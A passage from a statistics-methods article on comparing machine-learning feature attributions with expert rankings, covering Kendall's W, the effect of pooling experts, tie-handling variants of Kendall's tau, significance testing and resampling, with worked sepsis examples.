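These figures are much less impressive than they look, because the measure counts every pixel that both maps leave out as agreement. If a radiologist marks 4% of an image, a map that highlights nothing agrees on 96% of the pixels. On a healthy image with no marked area, it agrees on 100%. Zhu and colleagues found higher agreement for vision transformers than for convolutional networks, but the difference could partly reflect how much of the image each map highlights. A measure restricted to the highlighted and marked areas would be more informative.

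### What the experts think they are ranking

Features that predict an outcome well aren't always the ones that endanger patients, so researchers have to tell experts whether to rank features by medical importance or by usefulness to a model. For example, CLOUT gave a high risk score to patients prescribed a scopolamine patch, which doctors give to terminally ill patients to reduce airway secretions. A physician would rank the patch near the bottom for danger but might rank it near the top for predicting death, because doctors prescribe it when they already expect the patient to die. Another physician might say that, for the same reason, a useful model shouldn't rely on the prescription at all.

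The studies asked experts different questions. The physicians who evaluated CLOUT scored "clinical relevance" using their clinical knowledge or guidelines, which is closer to a question about medicine. Alfeo and colleagues asked how informative each feature would be for recognising the paper's bulk or resistance, which is closer to what the model does. The second question seems fairer for checking whether a model uses its inputs sensibly. It is also harder, because the expert has to consider how common a feature is, how reliably staff record it and what information the other features already provide.

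Overlap between features is a particular problem when experts rate them one at a time. A doctor could reasonably give both systolic and mean blood pressure the maximum score. A model that has one may gain little from the other, so one of them may rank low in its attributions. Asking the doctor to choose the only five features a model could use would reveal this redundancy.

Researchers also need to hide the model's ordering until the experts have finished, as the CLOUT researchers did. In the gestational diabetes study, specialists saw the model's top ten features and approved or rejected each one. Specialists who review a list this way may accept features they would never have suggested themselves.

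### Disagreement among experts

The table shows how each study compared a model with human judgment, and what its results reveal about disagreement among the judges.

| Study | Judges | Comparison with the model | Agreement among the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 paediatricians | Shared features in the top tens | Ratings averaged |
| *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* | 5 physicians | Pearson correlation | 0.71 on average |
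| Brankovic and colleagues | Administrators and a clinical specialist | Judgment in words | Not measured |
| Alfeo and colleagues | Production experts and data analysts | Share of features in the right tier | One joint verdict |
| Rafferty and colleagues | 2 radiologists | Grades from 0 to 3 | Same grade for 17 of 30 explanations |
| Zhu and colleagues | Radiologists who marked the images | Share of matching pixels | Not measured |

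None of these comparisons measures the rank correlation between a model's attributions and human experts' importance rankings. The last column matters for any such correlation because a model can't agree closely with a panel whose members disagree. A rho of 0.5 between a model and a doctor would be poor if doctors usually reached 0.9 with one another, but quite good if they usually reached 0.4.

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das and colleagues, 2016), an influential early study, reported how closely people's attention matched that of other people and of neural networks. Participants saw a blurred image with a question about it and sharpened the parts they needed to answer. Das and colleagues ranked regions of the image by this attention and compared the rankings with those from networks that answered the same questions. The average rank correlation was about 0.62 between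 people and about 0.26 between people and the best network. Since people matched each other only at about 0.62, a realistic target for the networks was nearer 0.6 than 1, and they fell well short of it.

In the CLOUT study, correlations between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. One physician gave low scores to a lactulose enema and to encephalopathy, which the other four all rated at least 4 out of 5. The researchers note that without this physician, CLOUT's average correlation with the physicians rises from 0.58 to 0.68. But the average correlation among the physicians also rises, from 0.70 to 0.78 on the paper's rounded figures, so the gap between the two averages narrows only from about 0.12 to 0.10.

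#### Kendall's W

With more than two experts, researchers often summarise the agreement with Kendall's W. Suppose m experts rank n features without ties. Let R_i be the sum of the ranks that feature i receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these sums and their average. Then

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If the experts agree completely, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If their rankings cancel out, the sums are equal and W is 0. The average rho over all pairs of experts follows directly from W:

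$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

Suppose three doctors rank five of the sepsis features as follows.

| Feature | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Sum | Pooled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Age | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Temperature | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

The average rank sum is 9, so S, the sum of squared deviations from it, is 16 + 9 + 0 + 4 + 25 = 54, and W is (12 × 54)/(9 × 120) = 0.6. The average rho is therefore (3 × 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.4. The pairwise rhos are 0.4 for doctors A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C, which also average 0.4.

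W makes agreement look better than the average rho does, especially for small panels. An average rho of 0 corresponds to a W of 0.33 for three experts and 0.1 for ten. A W of 0.6 means an average rho of 0.40 for three experts but 0.56 for ten, so researchers who report W should also report the panel size.

#### What counts as the ceiling

The agreement between experts isn't a strict limit for the model, although people often call it a ceiling. An ordering close to the panel's consensus can agree with each doctor better than the doctors agree with one another, because it leaves out their individual quirks. In the example, the pooled order has a rho of 0.9 with doctor A and 0.7 with each of the other two, an average of 0.77, compared with 0.4 between the doctors themselves.

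The strict limit on a model's average rho with the experts is the square root of W. If all rankings are shifted and rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and squares that add up to 1, rho between two rankings is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The model's average rho with the experts is then the same sum for the model's ranking and the average of the experts' rankings. The squares of that average ranking's entries add up to W, so the sum can't exceed √W.

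For the three doctors, no ordering could have an average rho above √0.6, or 0.77, and the pooled order nearly reaches that limit. A model with an average rho of 0.4 would agree with the doctors about as well as they agree with each other. A model with 0.6 would agree with them better than the typical doctor does, which would suggest that it is close to the consensus but not that the consensus is right.

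### What pooling hides

Researchers usually merge the experts' answers into one list before comparing it with the model's ranking. The merged list doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. In the example above, breathing rate comes third, although no doctor put it third. A model that reproduced the merged order would have a rho of 1, just as it would if all three doctors had given exactly that order, so readers couldn't tell from rho whether the doctors had agreed.

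Pooling physicians' scores also raises the correlation. CLOUT's average correlation with individual physicians was 0.58, but its correlation with their average scores was 0.64. The increase came from averaging, which cancelled some of the physicians' individual differences, rather than from any improvement in the model.

The size of this effect is roughly predictable. For rankings without ties, a model's correlation with the experts' average ranks equals its average rho with the individual experts divided by √W. The CLOUT physicians gave scores rather than ranks, but a similar calculation works approximately if their scores were equally spread out. Five raters with an average correlation of 0.70 correspond to a W of 0.76. Dividing 0.58 by √0.76, or 0.87, gives 0.67, close to the reported 0.64.

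By the same calculation, a sixth physician who agreed with each of the five at 0.70 would have a correlation of about 0.80 with their average. CLOUT's pooled score of 0.64 should therefore be compared with 0.80. Comparing it with 0.70 would make the model look closer to a physician than it is, because pooling raises the 0.64 but not the 0.70.

Pooling can determine which attribution method ranks first. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that their radiologists found RISE marginally better than SHAP and LIME. Averaged over both radiologists, RISE scored 0.75, SHAP 0.65 and LIME 0.40. But only the first radiologist preferred RISE, giving it 1.1 on average and SHAP 0.6. The second gave SHAP 0.7 and both RISE and LIME 0.4. RISE leads the pooled result because the first radiologist's preference was stronger. Reporting each expert's correlation with the model, along with the correlations between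 the experts, would let readers spot such cases.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A language model can rank 41 features in seconds, which makes it a convenient alternative to a panel. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only the feature names and a description of the prediction task. The models could often pick features about as useful for prediction as those chosen by standard statistical methods with access to the data. This suggests that language models have absorbed much general knowledge about which variables predict what, but it doesn't show that they would order the features as a particular group of specialists would.

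Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared a language model's ranking of clinical variables with SHAP attributions, using data from intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant, through the ChatGPT website, to rank 18 variables and give each a weight from 1 to 10. They then calculated Spearman's rho between this ranking and the mean absolute SHAP values of an XGBoost model that predicts death in hospital, and described the agreement as modest.

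The clinical studies above lack a rank correlation like this one, but no clinician supplied the other list here. The language model also predicted the deaths less well than XGBoost did. Its area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfectly separating those who died from those who survived) was 0.86 to 0.87, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.91 for XGBoost. That is well above guessing, so the language model's predictions clearly reflected some information about the risk factors. The modest correlation could mean that the language model's general medical knowledge doesn't fit these hospitals, that XGBoost relies on local patterns, or that the ranking the language model gives when asked differs from what drives its predictions.

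Kuo and colleagues also point out that the website didn't show the exact version of the model, so other researchers may not be able to reproduce the ordering. A panel of doctors isn't reproducible either, but researchers can at least measure how much its members disagree. Five rankings from one language model don't provide the same information. They may agree closely because they all come from a model with the same training history, and a high W would show only that the model is consistent.

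Before using a language model in place of doctors, researchers could have a small panel of doctors rank the same features and check whether the language model's ranking agrees with the doctors' rankings as well as those agree with one another. If it does, there is a case for treating the language model's ranking as one more doctor's opinion, but not as a substitute for the panel's consensus. In the three-doctor example, the consensus agrees with the individual rankings almost twice as well as they agree with one another.

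## How ties change the score

The sepsis lists had no ties, but expert rankings often have them. Statisticians have proposed several versions of Kendall's tau for lists with ties, and their values can differ widely. In one example below, they range from 0.49 to 0.97 for the same two lists.

### Where ties come from

Experts produce ties when they have fewer answer levels than features to rate. If the Taiwanese paediatricians rated all 41 features, at least 45 of the 820 pairs were tied, because the average ratings could take only 13 values. The number was probably much higher, since doctors rarely spread their ratings evenly. Sorting features into tiers produces even more ties. When Alfeo and colleagues' panel sorted 15 features into tiers of three, six and six, it tied 33 of the 105 pairs.

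Ties in model attributions occur mostly at zero. A feature usually gets an attribution of exactly zero if a decision tree never uses it or a lasso regression drops it (the lasso fits a linear model while pushing small coefficients to zero). If a model uses only 15 of its 41 inputs, the other 26 tie for last place and make 325 tied pairs.

Rounding also creates ties. *Kendall tau Rank Correlation Coefficients*, in the documentation of the R package ircor, gives an example in which two lists of ten scores have a tau of 0.20. Rounding one list to one decimal place creates a tie and raises tau to 0.22, and rounding the other list as well raises it to 0.25. Here the rounding happened to remove pairs on which the lists disagreed, but it could just as easily have lowered tau.

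### What a tie can mean

A doctor who gives age and temperature the same rating may think they are equally important, or she may think one matters more but be unable to say which. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) distinguishes these two readings. A tie can mean that the features belong in the same place or, as is usual in statistics, that a strict order exists but some information about it is missing.

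A blank is different from a tie, because a doctor who skips a feature has not compared it with anything. In *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018) therefore count only the pairs of features that both lists rank, and divide by the number of those pairs. If researchers left out the blanks but still divided by all pairs, a list that ranks two of three features would have a correlation of only 1/3 with itself.

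Ranking skipped features last can change tau by assigning the experts an opinion they never gave. Suppose the experts in the sepsis example had left temperature blank. Tau for the other five features is 0.60. Putting temperature at the bottom of the experts' list raises tau to 0.73, because the model also ranks it last.

### Five coefficients

All five coefficients below start from the same counts. As before, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. T_E is the number of pairs tied only in the experts' list, T_M the number tied only in the model's list, and T_B the number tied in both. The total number of pairs is N = n(n − 1)/2.

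**Tau-a** is the original formula from 1938, with ties left in the denominator:

$$\tau_a=\frac{C-D}{N}$$

Corsi and Urbano describe tau-a as the average tau over all the ways of breaking the ties at random. A tied pair is then equally likely to become concordant or discordant, so on average it adds nothing to the score. Tau-a therefore suits ties between items that were too close to order.

**Tau-b** comes from Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*. It replaces N with the geometric mean of the numbers of pairs that each list puts in order:

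$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_E)(C+D+T_M)}}$$

This also treats a tie as missing information, but it compensates for the loss by shrinking the denominator.

**Tau-c**, which the statistician Alan Stuart proposed in 1953, is meant for lists with different numbers of levels, such as three tiers against a full ranking. If m is the number of distinct values in the list that has fewer of them, then

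$$\tau_c=\frac{2(C-D)}{n^2(m-1)/m}$$

The denominator of tau-c is twice the largest possible value of C − D when the n features are spread evenly over m tiers. Tau-c can therefore reach 1 only if the tiers are equal in size.

**Gamma**, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, ignores every tied pair:

$$\gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

It measures agreement only on the pairs that both lists put in order.

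**Tau-x** comes from Emond and Mason (2002), in *A new rank correlation coefficient with application to the consensus ranking problem*. Escobedo and colleagues define it with a table of scores for each list, in which the entry for features i and j is 1 if i ranks above or level with j, and −1 if it ranks below. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables, adding the products and dividing by n(n − 1) gives tau-x. A pair tied in only one list adds 1 and −1, which cancel. A pair tied in both adds 1 twice, just like a concordant pair. The formula therefore simplifies to

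$$\tau_x=\frac{C-D+T_B}{N}=1-\frac{2\left(D+\tfrac12(T_E+T_M)\right)}{N}$$

Here a tie means that two features are equal, not that their order is unknown. A pair tied in both lists counts as agreement, and a pair tied in only one counts as half a reversal.

Emond and Mason argue that researchers should stop using tau-b to measure agreement, partly because it is undefined when either list ties everything. If a doctor rates every feature 5 out of 5, tau-b is 0/0 with any model, whereas tau-x is 0 with any full ranking and 1 with another list that ties everything. This objection is convincing if the doctor really thinks all the features are equally important, but an undefined result seems more appropriate if she just ticked the same box for every feature.

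### Experts who use tiers

Suppose the experts in the sepsis example sort the six features into three tiers of two: lactate and blood pressure, then breathing rate and age, then temperature and white cell count. The model's order is still blood pressure, lactate, breathing rate, white cell count, age, temperature.

The experts now leave three pairs tied. Of the other 12 pairs, only age and white cell count is discordant, so C = 11, D = 1 and T_E = 3. The table gives each coefficient and the highest value a full ranking could reach against these tiers.

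| Coefficient | Calculation | Value | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 10/15 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 10/√(12 × 15) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Tau-c | 20/24 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Gamma | 10/12 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Tau-x | (10 + 0)/15 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

All five scores were 0.60 when the experts gave a full ranking. The model and the experts' views have not changed since then. The scores rose because two of the three disagreements are now inside tiers, where they no longer count as discordant.

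The highest possible tau-b is 12/√(12 × 15) = 0.89, even for a model that agrees with the experts on every tier. In general, if only the experts' list has ties, the limit is the square root of the share of pairs that the experts put in order. For the tissue-paper panel's tiers of three, six and six, it is √(72/105), or 0.83. A reader who expected full agreement to score 1 would think the model had made mistakes. Dividing tau-b by its limit removes this problem and gives exactly gamma.

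Gamma has the opposite weakness, because a coarser expert ranking can make agreement look perfect. If the experts had used two tiers of three, the model's ranking would have been consistent with both tiers, and gamma would be 1. Tau-a would still be 0.60, and tau-b would be 0.77. Gamma would correctly show that the model agreed with every ordering the experts gave, but they would have ordered fewer pairs. Researchers who report gamma should therefore also report the number of pairs used to calculate it, which is 12 of 15 for three tiers and 9 of 15 for two.

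The best coefficient depends on what the tiers mean. If the experts didn't try to separate the features within a tier, gamma is the most natural choice, because it doesn't penalise the model for ordering them. If the experts meant that those features are equally important, tau-x is better. But a model's attributions are rarely exactly equal, so tau-x will penalise almost any model unless researchers also treat very close attributions as tied.

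The usual advice doesn't settle whether to use tau-a or tau-b when the expert ranking has ties. ircor's documentation describes tau-a as a measure of accuracy, for comparing estimated scores with true ones, and tau-b as a measure of agreement. Researchers often treat the experts as the reference, which is a reason to use tau-a. But in the documentation's example of tau-a, the ties are in the estimates. When the ties are in the reference, even a perfect model would score below 1 on tau-a.

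### Features that both sides call irrelevant

This example adds 14 features to the experts' full ranking of six. The experts call the new features irrelevant, and the model gives them zero attribution. The original features still contribute 12 concordant and 3 discordant pairs. Each original feature ranks above all 14 new ones in both lists, which adds 84 concordant pairs. The new features make 91 pairs with one another, all tied in both lists. So C = 96, D = 3, T_B = 91 and N = 190.

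| Coefficient | Calculation | Six features | Twenty features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 93/190 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Tau-b | 93/√(99 × 99) | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Tau-c | 186/342.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Gamma | 93/99 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Tau-x | (93 + 91)/190 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Tau-a falls because the 91 tied pairs enlarge its denominator but can't add to its numerator. Its highest possible value here is 99/190, or 0.52, so 0.49 is close to the maximum. Tau-b and gamma leave out the 91 tied pairs but gain the 84 easy ones, which far outnumber the three disagreements. Tau-x also counts the tied pairs as agreements. Tau-c falls because the lists are far from evenly spread over their seven levels.

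A model and a panel that both dismiss the same 14 features really do agree, and that agreement may reasonably raise a coefficient. But it can also hide disagreement about the six features that matter. If the model reversed the experts' order of those six, tau-b would still be 0.70 and tau-x 0.84. A hospital that cares whether the model gives lactate more weight than temperature should calculate tau for the six features separately, where it would be −1.

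Tau-x also needs a different baseline. If the model's list were shuffled at random, about 44 of the 190 pairs would be tied in both lists, so tau-x would average 0.23. Tau-a, tau-b and tau-c would average 0. Gamma would average about −0.07, because the number of pairs it counts varies between shuffles and is smaller when the lists disagree.

Spearman's rho has fewer versions. Researchers usually give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, then compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The 14 irrelevant features therefore each get rank 13.5. With the three tiers, rho rises from 0.77 to 0.84. With the 14 irrelevant features added, it is 0.99, and it would still be 0.92 if the model reversed the top six.

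### Breaking ties

Some researchers avoid choosing a coefficient by forcing tied features into an order. Three tiers of two features can be ordered in eight ways. Each of the three tied pairs becomes either concordant or discordant, so tau can be 7/15, 9/15, 11/15 or 13/15 (0.47 to 0.87). The average over the eight orderings is 0.67, the same as tau-a.

Breaking ties at random therefore adds noise to a number that tau-a gives exactly. Snow (2014), in *details of cor function*, raised this objection on a mailing list for R users, where he discussed "jittering", which separates ties by adding small random amounts to the scores. He asked whether the questioner was comfortable with a method that gives a different answer on every run. Researchers could still report the full range from 0.47 to 0.87 to show how much the missing information could matter. Tsatsanis (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty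 due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*, similarly treats ties that shouldn't be there as a source of uncertainty about tau.

Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, gives the same score every time but can bias it upwards. Corsi and Urbano show this for search engines, using rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two lists overlap and gives more weight to the top. Ordering tied documents by their ID numbers inflated the measured similarity because it put the same documents in the same order in both lists.

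If researchers put the 14 irrelevant features in alphabetical order in both lists, all 91 tied pairs become concordant and ordinary tau is 0.97. If they break the ties at random in each list separately, tau averages 0.49, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Tied features can also end up in the same order by accident. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so two lists sorted from the same spreadsheet will both keep its column order for ties.

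### Near-ties

Attributions can also be unequal but too close to tell apart. Lemaire and colleagues blamed near-ties for the low tau between two calculations of the same Shapley values. If every estimated attribution is within a distance ε of its true value, only pairs with estimates more than 2ε apart are certain to be in the right order. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, give similar guarantees for the rankings from their own importance score, provided the estimation errors are limited and the scores are far enough apart.

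One way to handle close scores is to group them and treat each group as a tie. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, which compares four attribution methods on databases with up to 140 columns. They set a threshold at 1% of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Going down the sorted list, they start a new group whenever a score is more than the threshold below the highest score in the current group.

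#### Testing the 1% threshold

The original sepsis attributions range from 0.02 to 0.34, so the threshold is 0.0032. The closest pair, white cell count at 0.11 and age at 0.09, differs by 0.02, about six times the threshold, so the rule creates no ties.

The retrained sepsis model, which relied almost entirely on blood pressure, gives a very different result. Its attributions run from 0.990 to 0.001, so the threshold is 0.0099. Breathing rate (0.010), white cell count (0.006), age (0.003) and temperature (0.001) now count as tied, although the attribution for breathing rate is ten times that for temperature. With the experts' full ranking, C is 8, D is 1 and six pairs are tied in the model's list. Tau-a falls from 0.60 to 0.47, gamma rises to 0.78, and tau-b happens to stay at 0.60.

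Blood pressure's large attribution sets the threshold for all the other features. This may be reasonable if the aim is to ignore differences that are tiny compared with the largest attribution. The rule doesn't show whether the differences are real, because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores.

The groups also depend on where the boundaries fall. On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold is 1. If a group starts at 10.0, a score of 9.1 joins it and a score of 8.9 doesn't, although 9.1 is much closer to 8.9 than to 10.0. No grouping rule can avoid this problem entirely, because each score in a series can be close to the next while the first and last are far apart.

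#### Using the estimation error instead

A threshold based on estimation error would depend on how much computation the researchers did. Suppose they estimate each of the original sepsis attributions by averaging a feature's contribution over 100 random orderings, and the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each attribution then has a standard error of 0.10/√100 = 0.01. If the errors are independent, the difference between two attributions has a standard error of 0.014. Two standard errors are 0.028, or about 9% of the range. White cell count and age are too close to tell apart by this standard, but under the 1% rule they would not be tied. The researchers would need about 7,800 orderings to reduce two standard errors to 1% of the range.

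Levi-Yosefi and colleagues used this kind of sampling for one of their four methods. They saved the running averages every hour and stopped when a graph of the hourly changes looked flat. A flat graph is weak evidence of precision, because each new hour counts for less in a longer average. If each hour adds the same number of independent samples, the typical hourly change after 26 hours is only about a fifth of the remaining error. The algorithm they used for the running averages can also track the variance, so standard errors would have taken almost no extra computation.

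Even with a good threshold, grouping nearly tied features overstates the doubt about their order. In the sepsis example, white cell count is 1.4 standard errors ahead of age. If the researchers redrew the attributions many times with errors of this size, the two features would keep their order about 92% of the time. Tau would be 0.60 in nearly all of the draws that kept the order and 0.73 in most of the others. Treating the pair as tied gives a tau-a of 0.67, as if the two orders were equally likely. Reporting how tau varies over the redrawn attributions requires no threshold and doesn't treat the pair as tied.

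### What software computes

Many papers report "Kendall's tau" without naming the version. It is often tau-b, because common software computes that by default. SciPy, a Python library, returns tau-b unless the user asks for tau-c, and doesn't offer tau-a. For the statistical language R, *Correlation, Variance and Covariance (Matrices)* from the R Project specifies tau-b when there are ties. SAS's *The CORR Procedure* also describes tau-b. Tau-x needs an add-on, such as an R package by D'Ambrosio.

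Snow suggested running a program on a small dataset with a known answer to find out which version it uses. The sepsis tiers work well for this, with a result of 0.75 meaning tau-b, 0.67 meaning tau-a or tau-x, and 0.83 meaning tau-c or gamma. The lists with 14 irrelevant features can then distinguish tau-a from tau-x and tau-c from gamma.

By default, both SciPy and R return a missing value if either list contains one. This is safer than a number based on an invented rank, but it only works if the researchers recorded blanks as missing, not as zero.

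#### P-values

Ties also affect the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two orderings were unrelated. SciPy computes an exact p-value only when there are no ties. By default, R does so only when there are no ties and fewer than 50 pairs of scores, according to the R Project's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*. Otherwise, both programs use a normal approximation, which can be poor for short lists.

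With three tiers of two, there are 90 equally likely ways to distribute the tiers over the model's six places, and three have at most one discordant pair. Another three are equally extreme in the opposite direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 6/90, or 0.067. The normal approximation gives 0.047. A team using the conventional cutoff of 0.05 would call the agreement statistically significant only because the program had switched to the approximation.

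According to the documentation of another R package, *Kendall rank correlation*, R's standard test gives a less accurate p-value than the package's own test when there are ties. *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in Rankings Containing Ties* (Sillitto, 1947) provides tables for lists of up to ten items in which one list has ties of two or three. Today a computer can go through all 720 orders of six features to calculate an exact p-value.

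#### What to report

A paper should name the version of tau and give the five counts C, D, T_E, T_M and T_B. Readers can then calculate tau-a, tau-b, gamma and tau-x, and tau-c if they also know the number of levels. The paper should also explain what the experts' ties meant, how the researchers handled blanks, and whether they rounded or grouped any attributions. For the sepsis tiers, most of this fits into two sentences: "The model agreed with the experts on 11 of the 12 pairs they ordered, and the experts left three more pairs tied because we asked only for tiers. Tau-b was 0.75, and the highest possible value was 0.89."

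## How the length of the ranking changes the score

A tau of 0.60 could easily arise by chance between two lists of six features, but hardly ever between two lists of 20. But in long lists, most pairs consist of two minor features, so tau can be high even when the lists disagree about the most important features, or low even when they agree about them.

### Short lists

Swapping two neighbours in a list without ties switches one pair between concordant and discordant, which changes tau by 4/(n(n − 1)), the smallest possible change. This step is 0.33 for four features, 0.20 for five and 0.13 for six. With five untied features, tau can take only 11 values, and 0.62 is not one of them, so a reported tau of 0.62 is a mistake.

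Researchers can judge how surprising a tau is by holding the experts' order fixed and counting how many of the possible model orders agree with it at least as well. They can compute the counts for each ranking length from the counts for rankings one feature shorter. A sixth feature can go into any of six places in an order of five, and each place adds a different number of discordant pairs, from 0 to 5. Six-feature orders with three discordant pairs therefore come from five-feature orders with three, two, one or no discordant pairs, so there are 15 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 29 of them.

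Of the 720 possible orders of six features, 1 has no discordant pairs, 5 have one, 14 have two and 29 have three. So 49 orders have a tau of at least 0.60, the value in the sepsis example. Another 49 have a tau of −0.60 or lower, which makes the two-sided p-value 98/720, or 0.14. With four features, even perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so no result can reach the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

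For longer lists, a normal approximation works well. If the two orders are unrelated, tau has a mean of 0 and a variance of

$$\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

For 20 features, the standard deviation of tau is 0.16, so a tau of 0.60 is 3.7 standard deviations above zero and has a p-value of about 0.0002. The table gives the smallest positive tau with a p-value below 0.05 for lists of different lengths.

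| Features | Step | Smallest significant tau | Pairs in the same order at that tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | None | – |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 41 | 0.002 | 0.21 | 61% |

### The same tau, different verdicts

Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, show how much these cutoffs matter. They trained models to predict which connections between stations would often run late in a given month. They ranked the features by SHAP for each month and computed tau between the rankings for consecutive months. Neither ranking comes from experts, but tau is calculated the same way. Four of their eight feature sets gave the following results.

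| Feature set | Features | Mean tau | Significant results out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9 | 0.831 | 71 |
| Weight (based on traffic volume) | 7 | 0.421 | 12 |
| Network, weight and weather | 34 | 0.367 | 58 |
| All features | 43 | 0.481 | 70 |

The set of 34 features had a lower mean tau than the set of seven, yet almost five times as many significant results. A tau of 0.43 has a p-value of 0.24 with seven features and below 0.0001 with 43. With 43 features, the cutoff for significance is a tau of about 0.207. This is also the lowest tau that Bao and colleagues found for that set, so the one non-significant result was probably just below the cutoff.

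The significance counts don't support Bao and colleagues' conclusion that the changes in the seven-feature ranking are "largely attributable to algorithmic noise". With seven features, even a tau of 0.62 isn't significant, so most of the 59 non-significant results could reflect rankings that were fairly similar. If all the rankings had been unrelated, about two of the 71 comparisons would have been significant, but 12 were. A better argument for noise is their finding that the distributions of these seven features changed significantly from month to month in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 85% for the weather features. When the ranking changes but the data stay much the same, likely causes are an unstable model and near-ties between attributions.

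### What the test leaves out

A significant tau shows only that the model's ranking matches the experts' better than a shuffled list usually would. With 41 features, a model can disagree with the experts on 39% of pairs and still reach significance. A medical student could probably do the same, as could a rule that ranks vital signs above administrative codes. A team that wants to claim that its model orders features as clinicians do needs to compare the model's agreement with the experts to that of other clinicians or a simple alternative ranking.

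The test also treats the features as separate pieces of evidence, although many of them overlap. Suppose a model and an expert panel rank ten vital signs with a tau of 0.42 and a p-value of 0.11. The hospital then records each vital sign twice, as a lowest and a highest value, and the model and the panel each rank the two versions next to each other. If they agree on which version ranks higher for half of the vital signs, tau for the 20 features is 0.40 and its p-value is about 0.014. The result is now significant, although the model and the panel agree no better than before.

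Someone chose the features, often because doctors thought they mattered or because the hospital already recorded them, so they are not a random sample from a larger population. A p-value calculated over features therefore doesn't indicate whether tau would be similar for other patients, another training run or another expert panel.

### Resampling patients, models and experts

Researchers can measure these kinds of uncertainty by repeating the comparison with one ingredient changed each time.

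To see how much the choice of patients affects tau, researchers can draw patients at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size. They then average the attributions over the new set, sort the features and recalculate tau. After a thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the taus shows how much the score depends on which patients were in the data. They should draw whole patients rather than single records. The Taiwanese pneumonia study, for example, used admission records, and some of the children may have been admitted more than once.

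This procedure keeps the model fixed, so it can't show whether a model trained on slightly different data would have a different ranking. For that, researchers have to redraw the training data or change the random seed, train again and compute new attributions. This takes more computation, but it matters most when a team wants to make a claim about a way of building models and not just about one trained model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, follow part of this approach to measure how well attribution methods agree with each other. They average the agreement over the test data, repeat the experiment several times and report error bars. The same design would work for comparing attributions with expert rankings.

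Small panels are harder to resample. Three doctors drawn with replacement can form only ten different panels, so it is simpler to leave out one doctor at a time. The three doctors from the earlier example ranked five of the sepsis features. The model ranks those five in the order blood pressure, lactate, breathing rate, age, temperature, which gives a tau of 0.80 with the pooled ranking. Tau rises to 0.90 without doctor A and falls to 0.70 without doctor B or doctor C (tau-a, because the smaller panels produce ties). With the individual doctors, tau is 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80. Reporting only the 0.80 would leave out how much tau depends on the choice of doctors.

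The range of taus from resampling is a good guide to how unstable the score is, but it isn't an exact confidence interval. Each resampled ranking contains the noise of the original data plus noise from the resampling, so its tau tends to be lower than the original tau when the original agreement is high. If the original tau is 1, for example, resampling can lower it but can't raise it.

### Long lists and their tails

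Reversing the top three features creates three discordant pairs, however long the list is. Tau is 0.40 for five features, 0.87 for ten and 0.97 for 20. A clinician might well consider a model that swaps the first and third most important features equally wrong in all three cases.

In a long ranking, tau can be low even when the model matches the experts' top features exactly. Suppose a panel and a model give the same top five out of 50 features, in the same order, but the other 45 are in random order. The list has 1,225 pairs. All 235 pairs that include a top-five feature are concordant, and the other 990 cancel out on average, so tau averages 235/1,225, or 0.19. This is almost exactly the cutoff for significance with 50 features, so about half the time a team would report no significant agreement with the experts.

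A tail like this is common, because many models rely heavily on a few inputs and barely use the rest. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace used tau to compare attention weights, which determine how much a language-processing network draws on each word, with other measures of the words' importance. They acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise to the coefficient.

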